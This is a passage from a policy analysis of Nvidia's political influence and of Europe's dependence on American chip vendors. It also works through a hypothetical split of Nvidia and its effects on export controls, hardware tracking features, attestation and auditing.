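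Nvidia's customers sometimes disagree with it too. In 2025 Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China and certain other countries. Microsoft supported it, but Congress left it out of that December's defense bill. Nvidia's influence still has limits, since the Chip Security Act was much closer to becoming law a year later despite industry objections.

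Some of Nvidia's political contacts are less public than its campaigns against bills. In August 2025, its general counsel, Tim Teter, asked Commerce Department investigators for information about their Megaspeed inquiry. The New York Times found no evidence that Nvidia influenced the outcome, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. But Teter's request put the investigators in an awkward position because they needed Nvidia's records.

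Huang also has a close relationship with Trump, who has disclosed owning Nvidia stock. After Huang resigned in November 2026, Trump publicly called for his return, and the board reinstated him the next day. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board decided after an assessment involving senior US officials. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but told Nvidia to continue its internal export-compliance investigation. Reuters found no sign that Trump was involved in the antitrust investigation. But officials deciding whether to sue Nvidia would know that the president had called its chief executive a "National Treasure".

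Nvidia seems to comply readily when officials make a specific, legally binding request, especially if it would lose only one customer. It resists more when a rule threatens a large market, such as China. A government that wants to govern AI through Nvidia should therefore expect more help with record-keeping than with limits on sales.

### Countries that depend on American vendors

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three ways a country can depend on foreign companies for AI computing: the data center may be abroad, a foreign company may own it, or the chips may come from a foreign vendor. If a French-owned data center in France used Nvidia GPUs, French officials could inspect the building and demand the owner's records, but they couldn't make Nvidia sign new firmware or stop the US government from restricting future shipments.

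European leaders discussed this kind of dependence at a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was riskiest, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026).

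The summit backed a proposal for a European chip-design company that would finish its first designs by 2028. The company would pool demand from makers of cars, aircraft, defense equipment and robots, according to InfoCom's *Κοινή διακήρυξη οκτώ ευρωπαϊκών εταιρειών για τη βιομηχανική AI* (2026). Chips for those products probably wouldn't replace Nvidia's GPUs in data centers. Eight European companies described their planned AI projects in a joint declaration, which gave no funding amounts.

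Europe has some power over the same supply chain through ASML. Vipra and Myers West noted that by 2023 the Dutch government required ASML to get approval before repairing certain machines in China or supplying spare parts for them. But withholding lithography machines from TSMC would also cut off Europe's own supply of chips, so it isn't a very credible threat against Washington.

More competition from AMD, Google or Amazon might lower European buyers' costs without making them much less dependent on the United States. All three are subject to the same American export rules as Nvidia.

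### Splitting Nvidia into two American firms

Suppose a court splits Nvidia into two equal American firms. Each gets half of Nvidia's sales and full rights to its designs and CUDA, and both keep using TSMC. The HHI for chip design would fall from about 4,820 to 2,680, still well above the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

#### Export controls

US export rules would apply to both firms because BIS defines controlled chips mainly by performance. Officials would need to combine both firms' sales records, since a smuggler could split an order between the firms so that neither noticed anything unusual.

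Competition would weaken voluntary restraint more. When Nvidia refused to sell to Megaspeed, Megaspeed lost its direct source of Nvidia GPUs. If there had been two firms, Megaspeed could have gone to the other one unless officials had told both to refuse. Each firm would also worry that careful vetting would drive honest customers to its competitor.

Competition would probably lower chip prices, which would make large training runs affordable for more developers. If chips accounted for half the cost of a $520 million training run and their price fell by half, the run would cost $390 million. The actual saving might be smaller, because TSMC and the memory makers could raise their prices while their capacity remained scarce.

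#### Built-in controls

Each firm would supply about 33% of the world's new computing power. If only one of them added a tracking feature, it would cover half as much of the stock as the same feature from Nvidia would today. The last column uses the earlier growth rates of 2.5 and 3.3 times a year. The last row previews the second version of the experiment, in which one successor is abroad.

| Who includes the feature | Share of new computing power | Share of the world's stock after one year |
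|---|---|---|
| Nvidia today | 65% | 39–45% |
| One of the two firms | 33% | 20–23% |
| Both firms | 65% | 39–45% |
| All American designers, with both firms in the US | 97% | 58–68% |
| All American designers, with one firm abroad | 64% | 39–45% |

A law could still make both firms include the feature. Without one, either firm might hesitate to require something like Fleet Intelligence, because buyers who disliked it could switch. But the government would gain a second source of technical advice. If one firm said location checks were infeasible while the other was already selling them, Congress could judge the claim more easily.

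The split would also make it harder to manage the key that signs firmware for older GPUs. If only one firm kept the key, the other couldn't update its customers' older GPUs. If both kept it, thieves could steal it from either firm.

#### Attestation and audit

An auditor would now have two roots of trust. Suppose each has a 2% chance of a serious compromise in a given year, and the chances are independent:

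chance that at least one fails = 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

chance that both fail = 0.02² = 0.04%

An auditor who accepts either firm's attestation is therefore twice as likely to face a compromise, though it would affect only half the chips. Repeating an important test on both firms' hardware is much safer, because a false result would go undetected only if both were compromised. At first the benefit would be smaller than these figures suggest, since the two firms would share old designs and possibly the same flaws.

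With more competition, recomputing a training run would gradually become harder, because the firms' new chips would probably begin to round numbers differently and the auditor would need access to both kinds. The cloud companies' records would hardly change. An invoice for 20,000 GPUs would be as useful as before if it stated which firm made them.

### Moving the second firm abroad

If the second firm were based in a country that doesn't follow American export policy, but still used TSMC, it could defeat an American embargo. Selling China about 15% of its output would roughly maintain China's share of the world's computing power.

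Washington could still try to stop the second firm through its foundry, as it did when it tightened rules to cut Huawei off from TSMC. That would require Taiwan's cooperation and might provoke the second firm's government. If the firm found another foundry that could make competitive chips, the United States would lose most of that power. Where the second firm is based therefore matters much more to export controls than how many firms there are.

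An American law on chip design would no longer bind the second firm, so coverage falls in the last row of the table. Congress could regain some of that coverage by requiring the feature in any accelerator used in an American data center. The five American hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's computing power, so a foreign vendor would have a strong reason to comply. Chips sold elsewhere might lack the feature or have a different one that reports to another government.

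A foreign vendor could help with attestation. Beijing summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20, and it presumably wouldn't accept Nvidia's word that an American developer was keeping an international agreement. Washington would be just as suspicious of a vendor under Beijing's control. If the two governments agreed to run the same test on chips from both countries, each could rely on the vendor it trusted more. Neither vendor could give a false pass on its own, but either could falsely report a failure, so the governments would also need a way to settle conflicting results.

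A U.S. auditor would have a harder time getting the second firm's sales records, because the firm is foreign and a subpoena might not reach them. The auditor could still use American cloud companies' invoices for work done on their chips. If a developer bought chips directly from the foreign firm and ran them in its own data center abroad, the auditor might need help from two other governments, one to get the sales records and one to inspect the site.
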